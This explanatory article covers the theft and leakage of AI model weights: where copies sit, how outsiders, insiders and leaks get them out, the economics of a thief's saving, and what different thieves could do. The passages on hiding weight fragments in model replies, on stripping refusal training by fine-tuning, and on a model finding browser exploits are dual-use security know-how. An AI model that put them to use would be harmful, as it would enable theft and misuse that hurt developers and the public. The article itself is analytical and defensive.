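# Theft and leakage of AI model weights, and who gains from the training investment

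## What model weights are and how they can leave a developer's hands

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has billions or trillions of them. The model's architecture specifies how the weights combine with one another and with a user's text, so a working model needs both. The weights are stored as an ordinary file or set of files. A developer may spend a great deal of money producing these files, but copying them takes little more than storage space and a network connection. Theft and leaks matter because whoever ends up with a copy has the result of the training without having paid for it.

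### Training and inference

Training starts from random weights. The developer gathers a very large body of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (three English words make about four tokens). Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token, works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have improved the prediction, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. It then repeats the process with the next batch of text. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2-1.5B, a small Chinese model with 1.5 billion weights, was trained on 7 trillion tokens. Later rounds of training change the same weights to turn the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions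 and declines certain requests.

Inference means running the finished model to produce answers. The weights no longer change. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe two phases. The model first processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass, and then it generates the answer one token at a time. For each possible next token i it computes a score zᵢ, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

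pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is a setting called the temperature. When it is near zero, the software almost always picks the highest-scoring token. Higher values spread the probability more widely, which makes the output more varied. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next one.

Every round of that loop uses the weights, so a machine that serves a model to customers must keep a copy that its processors can read for as long as the service runs. Customers never receive the weights. They send text to the developer's server, usually through an application programming interface (API), and receive text back.

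### How big the file is

For a model similar to OpenAI's GPT-4, Brown and colleagues assume 1.8 trillion weights, each stored as a 16-bit number:

1.8 × 10¹² weights × 16 bits = 2.88 × 10¹³ bits

2.88 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 8 = 3.6 × 10¹² bytes, or 3.6 terabytes

The count is an assumption, not a figure from OpenAI. The nonprofit research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024, and much later work on the subject starts from it. The report relies on an outside estimate for GPT-4 that is also in the terabytes.

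The 3.6-terabyte file fits on a single commercial hard drive, which a person could carry out of a building, but it is enormous to send as text. Brown and colleagues suppose that an average user receives ten pages a day from a chatbot, or 240,000 bits. At that rate, one user would need 120 million days to receive the whole file.

A developer can shrink a model by storing each weight with less precision. At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes up 0.9 terabytes. RAND notes that 4-bit versions still perform decently, and advises defenders to assume that a thief would take only 4 bits per weight. Smaller models are far easier to carry. At 16 bits per weight, Qwen2-1.5B takes up 3 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick.

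The largest models are somewhat easier to protect because a transfer of terabytes is easier to spot or block than a few pages of notes. RAND points out that the architecture is compact enough for an engineer to memorize. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) similarly contrasts weights with the know-how that goes into building models. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Someone who obtains the weights can also work out some of the techniques used to produce them.

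### Where copies exist

No developer of a widely used model has just one copy. RAND considers five environments in which weights need protection.

During training, a cluster of machines holds the weights while they are still changing. The training software also saves checkpoints, snapshots from which the run can restart after a failure, and each one is a complete model. In the research environment, staff fine-tune trained models (train them further on a narrower set of data) and run experiments on them. This environment also holds weights that the company has not yet released, which OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* ranks as the most important thing to protect there. The paper adds that protecting them is difficult because researchers need enough access to do their work.

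Internal deployment, where the company's own employees use the model, needs another running copy. The public API also needs one, and that copy has to stay reachable from the internet. The last of the five is on-premises deployment, in which a separate organisation runs the model on its own machines, so the safety of the weights depends partly on that organisation's security.

This list covers the copies a company knows about. RAND also warns of poorly guarded backups, checkpoints left over from old training runs, and temporary copies that researchers made and forgot. An attacker who finds one of these doesn't have to get past the protection around the main copy.

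### Why encryption does not settle the matter

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. RAND includes this basic precaution in the lowest of its five levels of protection. Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but they must be decrypted to run the model, because arithmetic on the scrambled numbers would produce nonsense. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* likewise says that nobody can use the files without first decrypting them and loading them onto a running system.

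An intruder who controls an inference server may thus find readable weights there, even if the copy in storage is encrypted. Brown and colleagues assume an attacker who can already read the weights on the server but still has to get them out.

Confidential computing narrows the gap by using hardware that decrypts the weights only inside a sealed area of the chip, which the machine's operator cannot look into. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly favoured it, but in mid-2024 RAND still judged it too immature for production use on AI chips.

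### Theft, leak and release

Weights can reach other people in four ways: an outsider steals them, an insider steals them, somebody leaks them by accident, or the developer publishes them on purpose.

An outsider has to take the most steps to steal weights. The attacker must get into the company's network, reach a machine that holds the weights, and then exfiltrate them, which means moving them out of the protected system without permission. One way in is to exploit a zero-day, a software flaw that has no fix because neither the vendor nor the wider security community knows about it yet. Another is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with a product or service that the target relies on. AI developers depend on many outside suppliers, from chip makers to the volunteers who maintain free software libraries, and RAND regards the software used in machine learning as less secure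 than most.

Attackers can also use a side channel, a physical trace of a computation, such as its timing, power use or sound, that reveals information about the data being processed. Many experts think it infeasible to extract terabytes of weights this way because side channels carry so little data. A decryption key is tiny, so it is much easier to extract, and an attacker who has copied the encrypted weights can use it to open them.

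An insider is someone who could use their authorised access to an organisation's systems to steal from it. They may already be past most of the obstacles that an outsider faces. Money and threats are the obvious ways to recruit insiders, but RAND stresses that recruiters need not reveal whom they work for. They might appeal to transparency when approaching an employee who thinks the company is too secretive, or describe a plan to slow AI down to one who thinks it is moving too fast. A patient state can also train its own candidates and have them apply for jobs.

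An outsider who logs in with an employee's stolen password is hard for the company's systems to distinguish from that employee, so RAND expects measures against insiders to stop some outsiders as well.

Weights can leak by accident when somebody sets the permissions on a storage folder wrongly or shares a link that gives too much access. RAND cites a 2023 Microsoft case in which a single access token with overly broad permissions exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, more than ten times the size of the model in the calculation above. The word "leak" also covers cases where people receive weights legitimately and then pass them on, even if they never worked for the developer. By RAND's count, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024.

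An owner can also release weights deliberately. A model whose weights anyone may download is called an open-weight model. OpenAI published two, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company withheld the architecture, training data and methods of its most advanced models. RAND observes that once a model is public, there is no point in guarding any particular copy of it.

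Open-weight models are useful evidence about what happens after weights are stolen. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, notes that developers cannot recall such models and that users can bypass the built-in safeguards, for instance by fine-tuning. The same would hold for a stolen copy of a closed model. Open releases cannot show how hard it would be to steal weights from a company that was trying to keep them.

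All four events give someone else the actual weights. Distillation instead means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. The new model imitates the stronger one but has different weights, and according to Brown and colleagues, it typically performs significantly worse.

An attacker who controls the server can use steganography, which hides data inside ordinary-looking content, to send out fragments of the weights in the model's replies to accounts the attacker has set up. The fragments are then collected and reassembled into the original file. This theft is easy to confuse with distillation because both use the model's replies, but it doesn't involve training a new model to imitate the old one.

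### No recall, and perhaps no alarm

A developer can't disable stolen weights the way a company can disable a stolen password by changing it. The file contains all the numbers the model learned in training, so a thief who has suitable hardware and knows enough about the architecture can run the model without contacting the developer. The stolen copy will keep working even if the developer closes accounts, rebuilds its servers or trains a better model. If the thief shares the file, each recipient can make more identical copies.

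A court might order one holder to delete the file, but it could hardly reach unidentified holders. Brown and colleagues tested a hidden watermark in the weights that could later show where and when a copy was taken. That would help an owner prove a theft and find the security weakness that allowed it, but it would not recover the file.

The owner may also never learn of the theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the service running as before. The signs are indirect, such as an unusual entry in an access log or a rise in outgoing traffic, and normal activity can hide both. Staff and servers read the weights constantly, and according to Rinberg and colleagues, an inference provider often has to let hundreds of gigabytes a day flow in and out of its data centres.

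The chance of noticing a theft depends heavily on its speed. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who has compromised 10,000 servers and takes one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a 3.6-terabyte model, that is 360 megabytes per server, and the theft could be over before anyone could react. A leak that lasts days or weeks gives the company's security team time to step in. One that takes months or years is harder to detect, but the model may have lost much of its value by the time the thief has the whole file.

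Experience outside AI suggests that long delays in detection are common. RAND reports that most intrusions by well-resourced, persistent attackers go undiscovered for years, and cites its own 2017 finding that a median of five years passed between an attacker discovering a zero-day and an outside party detecting it. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state operations they knew of had never become public. These figures come from other kinds of target, and an AI company might do better because it has only a handful of very large files to watch. Even so, a developer's statement that it knows of no theft is weaker evidence than it sounds, particularly when the suspected thief is a state.

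## What a stolen copy saves: training cost against running cost

The economic case for stealing weights is short enough to set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Training a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time) is a large fixed cost. The developer pays it once, however much anyone uses the model afterwards.
2. The weights embody what the developer paid for.
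3. Copying them costs almost nothing.
4. Using them takes only the model's architecture and hardware for inference.
5. Therefore a thief gets the capability without paying the fixed cost.

RAND made this argument in 2024 to explain why it was writing about weights rather than source code or training data. The weights are the product of all the hard parts of training: thousands of processor-years of computation in GPT-4's case, a rumoured 10 terabytes or more of training data, and the developer's own improvements to the method. Someone who already has the weights can skip all of this work, which anyone reproducing the model from scratch would have to do. RAND thought a thief might even work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

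*CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a paper on disguising how weights sit in a chip's memory, overstates what a competitor would gain from a stolen model. It claims the competitor could serve the model at negligible marginal cost and so eliminate the owner's advantage entirely. But serving a frontier model to many customers is expensive, and the owner has some advantages that the weights don't contain.

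### RAND's figures, worked through

RAND quotes reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. For inference it gives an estimate of less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. Dividing GPT-4's training cost by that price shows how much text a thief could generate before spending as much as the training run:

$78,000,000 ÷ $0.005 = 15.6 billion lots of a thousand tokens, or 15.6 trillion tokens

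At three words for every four tokens, that is about 11.7 trillion words, or 117 million books of 100,000 words each. At the same price, Gemini Ultra's training cost would buy about 40 trillion tokens.

RAND also gives its inference price as "$0.0065 per word", but this should be per thousand words. A thousand words make about 1,333 tokens, which cost roughly two-thirds of a cent at $0.005 per thousand tokens. At the price RAND printed, inference would cost a thousand times more, and $78 million would buy about 120,000 books instead of 117 million.

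Theft still saves money beyond 15.6 trillion tokens, because a company that trains its own model has to pay for inference too. The thief saves the whole training cost at any level of use, but that saving becomes a smaller share of the total as use grows. Someone who generates 1 trillion tokens with a stolen GPT-4 pays about $5 million instead of the $83 million it would have cost to build and run the model, a saving of 94%. Someone who generates 156 trillion tokens pays $780 million instead of $858 million, a saving of 9%. Theft therefore helps a thief with modest needs much more than one who wants to run a mass-market service.

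### The same sum for 2025 and 2026

Developers rarely publish what a training run cost, so outsiders estimate it from the amount of arithmetic involved, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this conversion:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI training. Utilisation is the fraction of its theoretical peak speed that the chip reaches in practice. The figure 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Denain and Wu assume a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a utilisation of 15% to 35% for the main phase of training, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour.

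The research organisation Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With the middle of each range, the formula gives:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.25 × 3,600) ≈ 562 million GPU-hours

562 million × $2.25 ≈ $1.26 billion

The ends of the ranges give $0.6 billion and $2.8 billion. The upper half of that is probably too high for Grok 4, because Denain and Wu chose low utilisation figures to suit the H800, which has slower memory and connections than the otherwise similar H100. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run to date in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and puts it in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. The estimates in that chart count energy and each run's share of the hardware price, spread over time, which tends to come to less than renting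 the hardware. A range of $500 million to $1 billion seems fair for a top training run of 2025.

Prices per token for the best models have also risen. In early 2026 OpenAI charged $14 per million output tokens for GPT-5.2, while RAND's figure implies $5 per million for GPT-4. At $14, a thief could generate 36 trillion tokens for $500 million, or 71 trillion for $1 billion. That is two to five times RAND's 15.6 trillion, so the fixed cost has grown faster than the running cost, and the argument is somewhat stronger than it was in 2024.

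The comparison is rough because it sets one company's training cost against another's prices. List prices include profit, which a thief running its own copy doesn't pay. But a developer with millions of customers keeps its machines busy all day, while a thief whose machines sit idle half the time would pay about twice as much for each token.

### The final run and everything before it

These training figures cover only the final run, which produces the released model. Before that run, a developer also pays for smaller-scale experiments, artificial training data, and models it never releases. Denain and Wu compared spending on final runs with this other spending at three companies. For OpenAI, they used an earlier estimate for 2024. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, they used the spending each company disclosed before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and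 estimated the cost of the final runs with the formula above.

| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The estimates have wide error bars. A single video model accounts for much of MiniMax's share, which drops to about 12% without that model's family. Still, all three companies spent most of their research compute on work other than final training runs.

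Stealing one OpenAI model in 2024 would have saved the thief less than the $5 billion OpenAI spent, because that money paid for several models and for research that will go into later ones, and much of it went on ideas that failed. A follower can avoid repeating those failures by reading the published papers, hiring people who know what worked, or studying the leader's model from outside. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns from the frontier could in principle replicate a result for a fraction of the original cost.

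In practice, companies that borrow others' ideas still need substantial experiments of their own. Epoch AI observes that MiniMax and Z.ai, both followers, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. DeepSeek likewise said that the $5.6 million it reported for the final run of its V3 model left out earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an outside estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware, but that hardware served many projects. The cost of reproducing V3 must therefore lie somewhere between the two figures.

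Company-wide spending is an even worse measure of a model's price. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025 out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI. Much of this money pays for answering customers' questions, and a thief who wanted to answer as many would have to pay for that too.

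### The thief's net saving

The conclusion of the argument leaves out what the thief does have to pay. A fuller statement is:

net saving = R − (T + D + I)

R is the replacement cost, what the thief would otherwise spend to get the same capability. T is the cost of the theft itself, such as staff, bribes and software flaws bought or discovered for the purpose. D is the cost of recovering a working model from what the thief took, which covers decrypting the file, piecing fragments together and working out the architecture. I is the cost of setting up inference. The cost of generating each token afterwards doesn't appear because the thief would also have to pay it to run a model of its own.

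Nobody has published reliable figures for T, D or I, so these figures are invented for illustration. Suppose the replacement cost is $1 billion, the theft costs $50 million, recovery costs $10 million, and setting up inference costs $40 million. The net saving is then $900 million.

The theft might fail, though, and the thief pays for the attempt either way. With a one-in-ten chance of success, the expected saving is:

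0.1 × ($1,000 million − $10 million − $40 million) − $50 million = $45 million

That is still a gain, but only a twentieth of the first figure.

The replacement cost, R, depends on who the thief is. For a rival developer, it may be close to the full cost of building the model. A firm that only wants to use a model can pay for the API or download an open-weight model, so theft saves it very little. For an attacker who wants the model without its safeguards, R may be high because the developer doesn't sell that version. A thief who could never have trained such a model gains a capability that was otherwise out of reach, rather than a saving.

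The formula also leaves out time. Anthropic said in its prospectus that training a frontier model can take weeks or months, and experiments come before that. Someone who steals a finished model skips the wait, which might be worth more to a government or a close competitor than the money saved.

### How fast the saving shrinks

Replacement cost is highest on the day the developer finishes the model. Afterwards researchers find more efficient ways to train, and a newcomer can reach the same performance with less computation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If the cost in dollars falls in step, then after t months:

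R(t) = R(0) × 2^(−t/8)

The table applies this to the invented example, holding the thief's own costs at $100 million.

| Months after training | Replacement cost | Net saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 million | $900 million |
| 8 | $500 million | $400 million |
| 16 | $250 million | $150 million |
| 24 | $125 million | $25 million |
| 32 | $62.5 million | −$37.5 million |

In two years the replacement cost falls by 87.5%, but the net saving falls by 97% because the costs of theft don't change. After about 27 months, training a model would cost the thief less than stealing one. The replacement cost also falls while a theft is in progress. It drops by $83 million in the first month, and a thief who needs a year to extract the whole file ends up with a model that would then cost about $354 million to replace.

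The eight-month figure is an average over a period that ended in 2023, and the pace may have changed since. It covers only compute, while R also includes staff and data, which may not get cheaper at the same rate. Cheaper chips, however, would make the dollar cost fall faster. The calculation also assumes that whoever trains the replacement knows the newer techniques. A company that keeps its best methods secret slows the fall in cost for everyone else, so its old weights stay worth stealing for longer.

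The falling price of *using* a model at a given level of performance is a separate trend that is easy to confuse with this one. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to a thousandfold at some levels of performance. None of these rates belongs in the formula for R(t), because they measure the cost of using a model, not the cost of training one.

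Cheaper use also gives the thief better legal alternatives. By early 2026 OpenAI was charging $0.40 per million output tokens for GPT-5 nano, a small model that scores higher than GPT-4 on the published benchmarks. A thief still running a stolen copy of GPT-4 at RAND's figure of $5 per million would have been spending over twelve times as much for worse answers. Newer chips would have narrowed that difference, but the theft would hardly have been worth the trouble.

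Free alternatives also catch up. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI found that open models small enough for a personal computer trailed the frontier by a year or less. R can therefore fall to almost nothing much sooner than the eight-month halving suggests, if the thief needs only a fixed level of ability and is willing to wait.

Stolen weights might keep some value beyond this, because a thief can fine-tune them or use them to generate training data for a successor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish weights, which give a thief an immediately usable capability, from algorithmic insights, which a competent developer can apply to successive generations of models. A thief who steals one set of weights gets one model, and would have to steal again or learn to build models to keep up with the owner.

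Each new generation of models also restores the incentive to steal. Epoch AI estimated the training costs of 45 frontier models and found that they grew 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, two years after a $1 billion run, the newest model would cost about $5.8 billion to train. The old model is hardly worth stealing by then, but the developer has a newer one that is much more valuable.

### What the owner loses

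The owner still has the model after a theft, and had already spent the money to train it. The owner's loss is the future income that the copy takes away. This can be much smaller or much larger than the thief's saving. A foreign intelligence service that uses a stolen model in secret may save $900 million without the owner losing any customers. If the thief posts the file online instead, each person who downloads it may save very little, but the owner could lose a whole line of business.

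A stolen copy threatens the developer's revenue because a competitor using it has less spending to recover. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training and expects to sell 100 trillion tokens. It must charge $10 per million tokens above its running costs to recover the training cost. A competitor that spent $100 million on theft and setup needs to charge only $1 per million above its running costs at the same volume, so it can undercut the developer and still make a profit. If developers come to expect this, they have less reason to pay for the next training run, because they will bear its full cost and may have to share the proceeds with thieves.

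It is uncertain how much of this would happen, since companies don't buy a model on price alone. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, gives benchmark leads a half-life of six to 12 months but argues that customers' switching costs last longer. Its main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which brings in $2.5 billion a year and is built deep into customers' software and compliance procedures. A thief would have none of those connections and no support staff, and few large companies would knowingly buy from one. Jain and colleagues' claim that theft entirely removes the owner's advantage therefore fits a developer that sells only access to its model better than it fits Anthropic.

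Fast progress also limits how much the owner can lose. If a lead lasts only a year or so, theft can take away at most the remainder of that year. A lead that was about to end is not worth much, although those last few months of high prices may matter to a developer that needs them to pay for its next model.

### Why a developer may spend too little on security

RAND distinguishes two reasons to protect weights. One is commercial, to guard intellectual property, and has always existed. The other is public security, which becomes more important as models become able to help with things like cyberattacks or biological weapons. A company bears the commercial loss directly, but most of the harm to public security falls on people who are neither its shareholders nor its customers.

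Economists call such a cost to outsiders an externality, and they usually predict that a company will do too little to prevent it. In another invented example, a security measure costs $60 million and cuts the chance of theft from 10% to 5%. A theft would cost the company $1 billion, so the measure reduces its expected loss by $50 million, and a company that counts only its own losses won't buy it. If the same theft would do another $4 billion of harm to everyone else, the measure prevents $250 million of expected loss in total, and the public would want the company to buy it.

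Secrecy probably makes the problem worse. A company that never discovers a theft can't connect it with lost sales, and customers have little way to judge how well a developer guards its weights, so they can't reward the careful ones.

The prediction of too little security doesn't hold for every model. When a stolen model has no dangerous abilities, some of the owner's loss is a gain to others, who get the same service for less. Leaving aside the damage to future investment, the owner may lose more than the public does, in which case the company has reason enough to protect the file. The case for expecting too little security is strongest for models that could do serious harm in the wrong hands, and the public has the most at stake with those models.

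Security can delay training as well as require equipment and staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its prospectus it had delayed training a new base model to strengthen its safeguards against weight theft. The company warned investors that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue. Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that training for its next model would start at least six weeks late, to improve both the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend).

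So at least one developer, Anthropic, accepts a real cost for security. Its directors must weigh the public interest alongside that of shareholders, so it is not the purely profit-seeking company of the example, and a firm without such a duty might choose differently. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares jumped on the news. Investors may have thought that better security protects future profits, or they may have liked something else in the announcement. A rise in the share price can't show whether the company now spends enough on security, because shareholders, like the company, bear only a small part of the harm that a stolen model could do.

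## What different thieves could do with a stolen model, and what would limit them

A government that copies a model in secret, a company that wants to sell access to it and an activist who wants everyone to have it would all steal the same file. However, they would need very different amounts of hardware for their purposes and would face different obstacles. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee considers possible motives and doubts several of them. Banerjee dictated the post in seven minutes and polished it for an hour, and it offers reasoning rather than evidence, but it is still a useful check on the assumption that anyone would profit from a stolen model.

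### The hardware a stolen model needs

To run a model at a useful speed, a thief has to fit its weights into the memory of the chips that do the arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes. The 1.8-trillion-weight model from the earlier example takes up 900 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight:

900 ÷ 80 = 11.25, so at least 12 chips

The chips also need room for the text they are working on, and H100s usually come eight to a server, so two servers with 16 chips are a realistic minimum. At the earlier rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour, they would cost:

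16 × $1.50 × 8,760 hours ≈ $210,000 a year

16 × $3.00 × 8,760 hours ≈ $420,000 a year

An uncompressed copy needs six servers and costs three times as much. Even a model ten times larger would cost only a few million dollars a year at 4 bits per weight. The $40 million for setting up inference in the earlier invented example therefore suits a thief with a great many users. A small team would need far less. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that some open-weight models require specialised hardware but others run on a personal device.

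Two servers might be enough to run the model for a group of analysts or hackers, but a service for the public would need far more. The thief's costs depend much more on the number of users than on the size of the model file.

### Why the safeguards don't bind a thief

Some of a developer's safeguards are separate from the model and run on the developer's own systems. Filters check questions and answers, monitoring looks for signs of misuse, and the developer bans customers who break the rules. Someone running a copy elsewhere never connects to those systems, so the developer can't see or block their requests. The UK government's AI Security Institute makes the same point about open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

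Refusal training is different because it changes the weights themselves to make the model decline harmful requests, so a thief who steals the weights also gets this safeguard. But further training can weaken the refusals, and AISI considers refusal training often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights.

Removing a model's safeguards can be cheap. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. That is a few millionths of what a top training run cost in 2025. But the figure comes from a blogger and covers only one model, whose safeguards seem to have been weak to begin with. In Anthropic's simulated tests, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), simple techniques got past those safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never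 worked against Claude.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in that comparison. The result for Claude also describes a safeguarded service, while someone with a stolen copy would face only the refusals in the weights. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, likewise warned in its 2026 assessment of the earlier GLM-5.2 that users who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, even if these resist manipulative prompts well. Public tests of this kind use open-weight models, so a closed model's refusals might cost more than $1,200 to remove, but the cost would probably not deter someone who had just stolen a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

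### A state

A state could use a stolen model to find flaws in other countries' software, sort through intercepted messages or watch its own population. Banerjee lists mass surveillance and weapons development among the likely misuses. An intelligence service could do some of this through an ordinary paid account, but the developer could read its questions and might close the account.

A foreign state also can't rely on being allowed to buy access. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a US Commerce Department directive of 12 June 2026 that required a licence to export two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers. Neither Anthropic nor the government could have disabled a stolen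 copy.

Banerjee sees the clearest value in stealing an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. In Banerjee's example, a future OpenAI model makes the company's researchers five times faster. If a state stole it and got the same speed-up, its researchers could do ten months of work in two, which might let a country that was behind overtake the leader. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model that didn't provide such a speed-up may not be especially valuable.

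The state would probably not get the full benefit, however, because much of AI research consists of experiments that need a lot of computing power. A fivefold speed-up inside OpenAI would depend on OpenAI's chips as well as its model. A state with a tenth as many chips might come up with ideas just as fast but would wait much longer to test them. Running thousands of copies of the model as researchers would also take a data centre, and the chips they used would be unavailable for experiments.

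Thieves also face a problem of timing. Banerjee suggests that a company would tighten its security after a theft, so the attacker might get only one chance. A state would then have to choose between stealing a model early, which would soon be out of date, and waiting for a better one at the risk of losing its way in. But the company may not notice the theft, and Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if attackers got many chances.

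A state could also sell a copy to another government. Banerjee mentions a price of $100 million or more but doubts that many would pay it. The buyers would probably be countries racing to build advanced AI, and they could download a free model only a few months behind.

### A rival company

A company could try to sell access to the stolen model for less than the owner charges. Banerjee thinks this would fail because the owner has more chips and gets more out of each one. The earlier example, in which the owner needed a margin of $10 per million tokens and the thief only $1, seems to suggest otherwise, but it assumed that both had the same running costs.

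Suppose the owner pays $4 per million tokens to run the model and the thief, with worse hardware and fewer customers, pays $8. The owner has to charge $14 to recover all its costs, including training, while the thief can make a profit at $9. But the owner has already spent the training money, so it is better off cutting its price to $8 than losing the customers. At $8 it still earns $4 per million tokens over its running costs, while the thief covers its running costs but not the cost of the theft. Below $8 the thief loses money on every sale.

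Banerjee is therefore right that the thief would have trouble making money, provided the owner is willing to cut its price. The owner could still be badly hurt, because it would earn $4 towards its training costs instead of the $10 it had planned on.

Banerjee allows one exception, a stolen model that the owner has not released and that is better value than anything on sale. Even then, Banerjee expects the owner to respond by releasing its best model, though corporate bureaucracy might delay the release.

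The thief would also have to compete with cheap legal models. AISI compared the cost, at developers' advertised prices, of having different models use 100 million tokens to attempt a long simulated cyberattack. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cost roughly $85, GLM-5.2 an estimated $46, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open Chinese model, $1.19. Customers who mainly want a low price therefore already have a legal option, though DeepSeek's model got less far in the attack than the Claude models did.

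A thief who sells access to the model also risks discovery. The owner could buy an account and check whether the model responds to a secret phrase planted during training, which is one of several ways to recognise a copy. If caught, a company with customers, property or suppliers abroad would risk lawsuits and trade sanctions. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the US government seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, to protect American investment in frontier models.

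Using a stolen model privately is safer for the thief than using it publicly. A rival's engineers could examine the model on a few servers, or have it write training data for a model of their own. They could see outputs that the owner hides from its customers, and nobody would limit how many questions they asked. This work requires a skilled research team, which a rival developer already has.

### Criminals and terrorists

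A criminal group has little use for an AI research assistant and may want only a capable model that doesn't refuse. The tests of GLM-5.3 give an idea of what such a group could do. Vonk recounts that one of Anthropic's researchers had the model work for a day on a local copy of a popular browser, giving it less than an hour of attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that reads files from a visitor's computer.

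In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report in which the same model built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser. The model worked from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and each attack cost roughly $1,000. A gang that could afford these attacks could also afford to rent two servers, though it might need a false identity to do so.

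Stealing the weights is the larger obstacle. Small groups are less able than states to break into a guarded company, and most would probably have to wait for someone else to steal the weights and then buy or download them. Criminals can also get much of what they want from GLM-5.3 without stealing anything.

A model without safeguards might help terrorists make a biological weapon by explaining a procedure or correcting a mistake, but they would still have to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work. Hardware would hardly limit them, since a handful of people asking questions need very little computing power.

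### Someone who publishes the weights on principle

A thief who believes that AI should belong to everyone needs only somewhere to store the file and a connection to upload it, because the people who download the model run it on their own hardware. The file is 900 gigabytes, so most of those people couldn't run the whole model at home, but universities, companies and gangs could rent servers, and any of them could make smaller versions for others.

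Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to do this because it would reveal the theft and damage its relations with the victim's government. That leaves activists, who Banerjee thinks are unlikely to succeed unless AI makes hacking much easier for weak attackers. Even then, Banerjee argues, states would be the bigger worry.

Comparing thieves by what they could do with a model themselves understates the danger of publication. Once the file is public, every state, company and criminal group can get it, including those that could never have stolen it. The person who publishes it might be an employee, who would not have to hack anything. Prosecution may deter some people, but it can't undo the release.

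Publication is better for the company than a secret theft in one way, because it finds out at once and can warn software makers and governments about what the model can do.

### Whether a free model would do instead

Banerjee's objection about sales applies to nearly every thief. If anyone can download a model only a few months behind the best, a stolen model is worth only as much as a few months' lead. The strength of the objection depends on how far behind open models are, and estimates differ.

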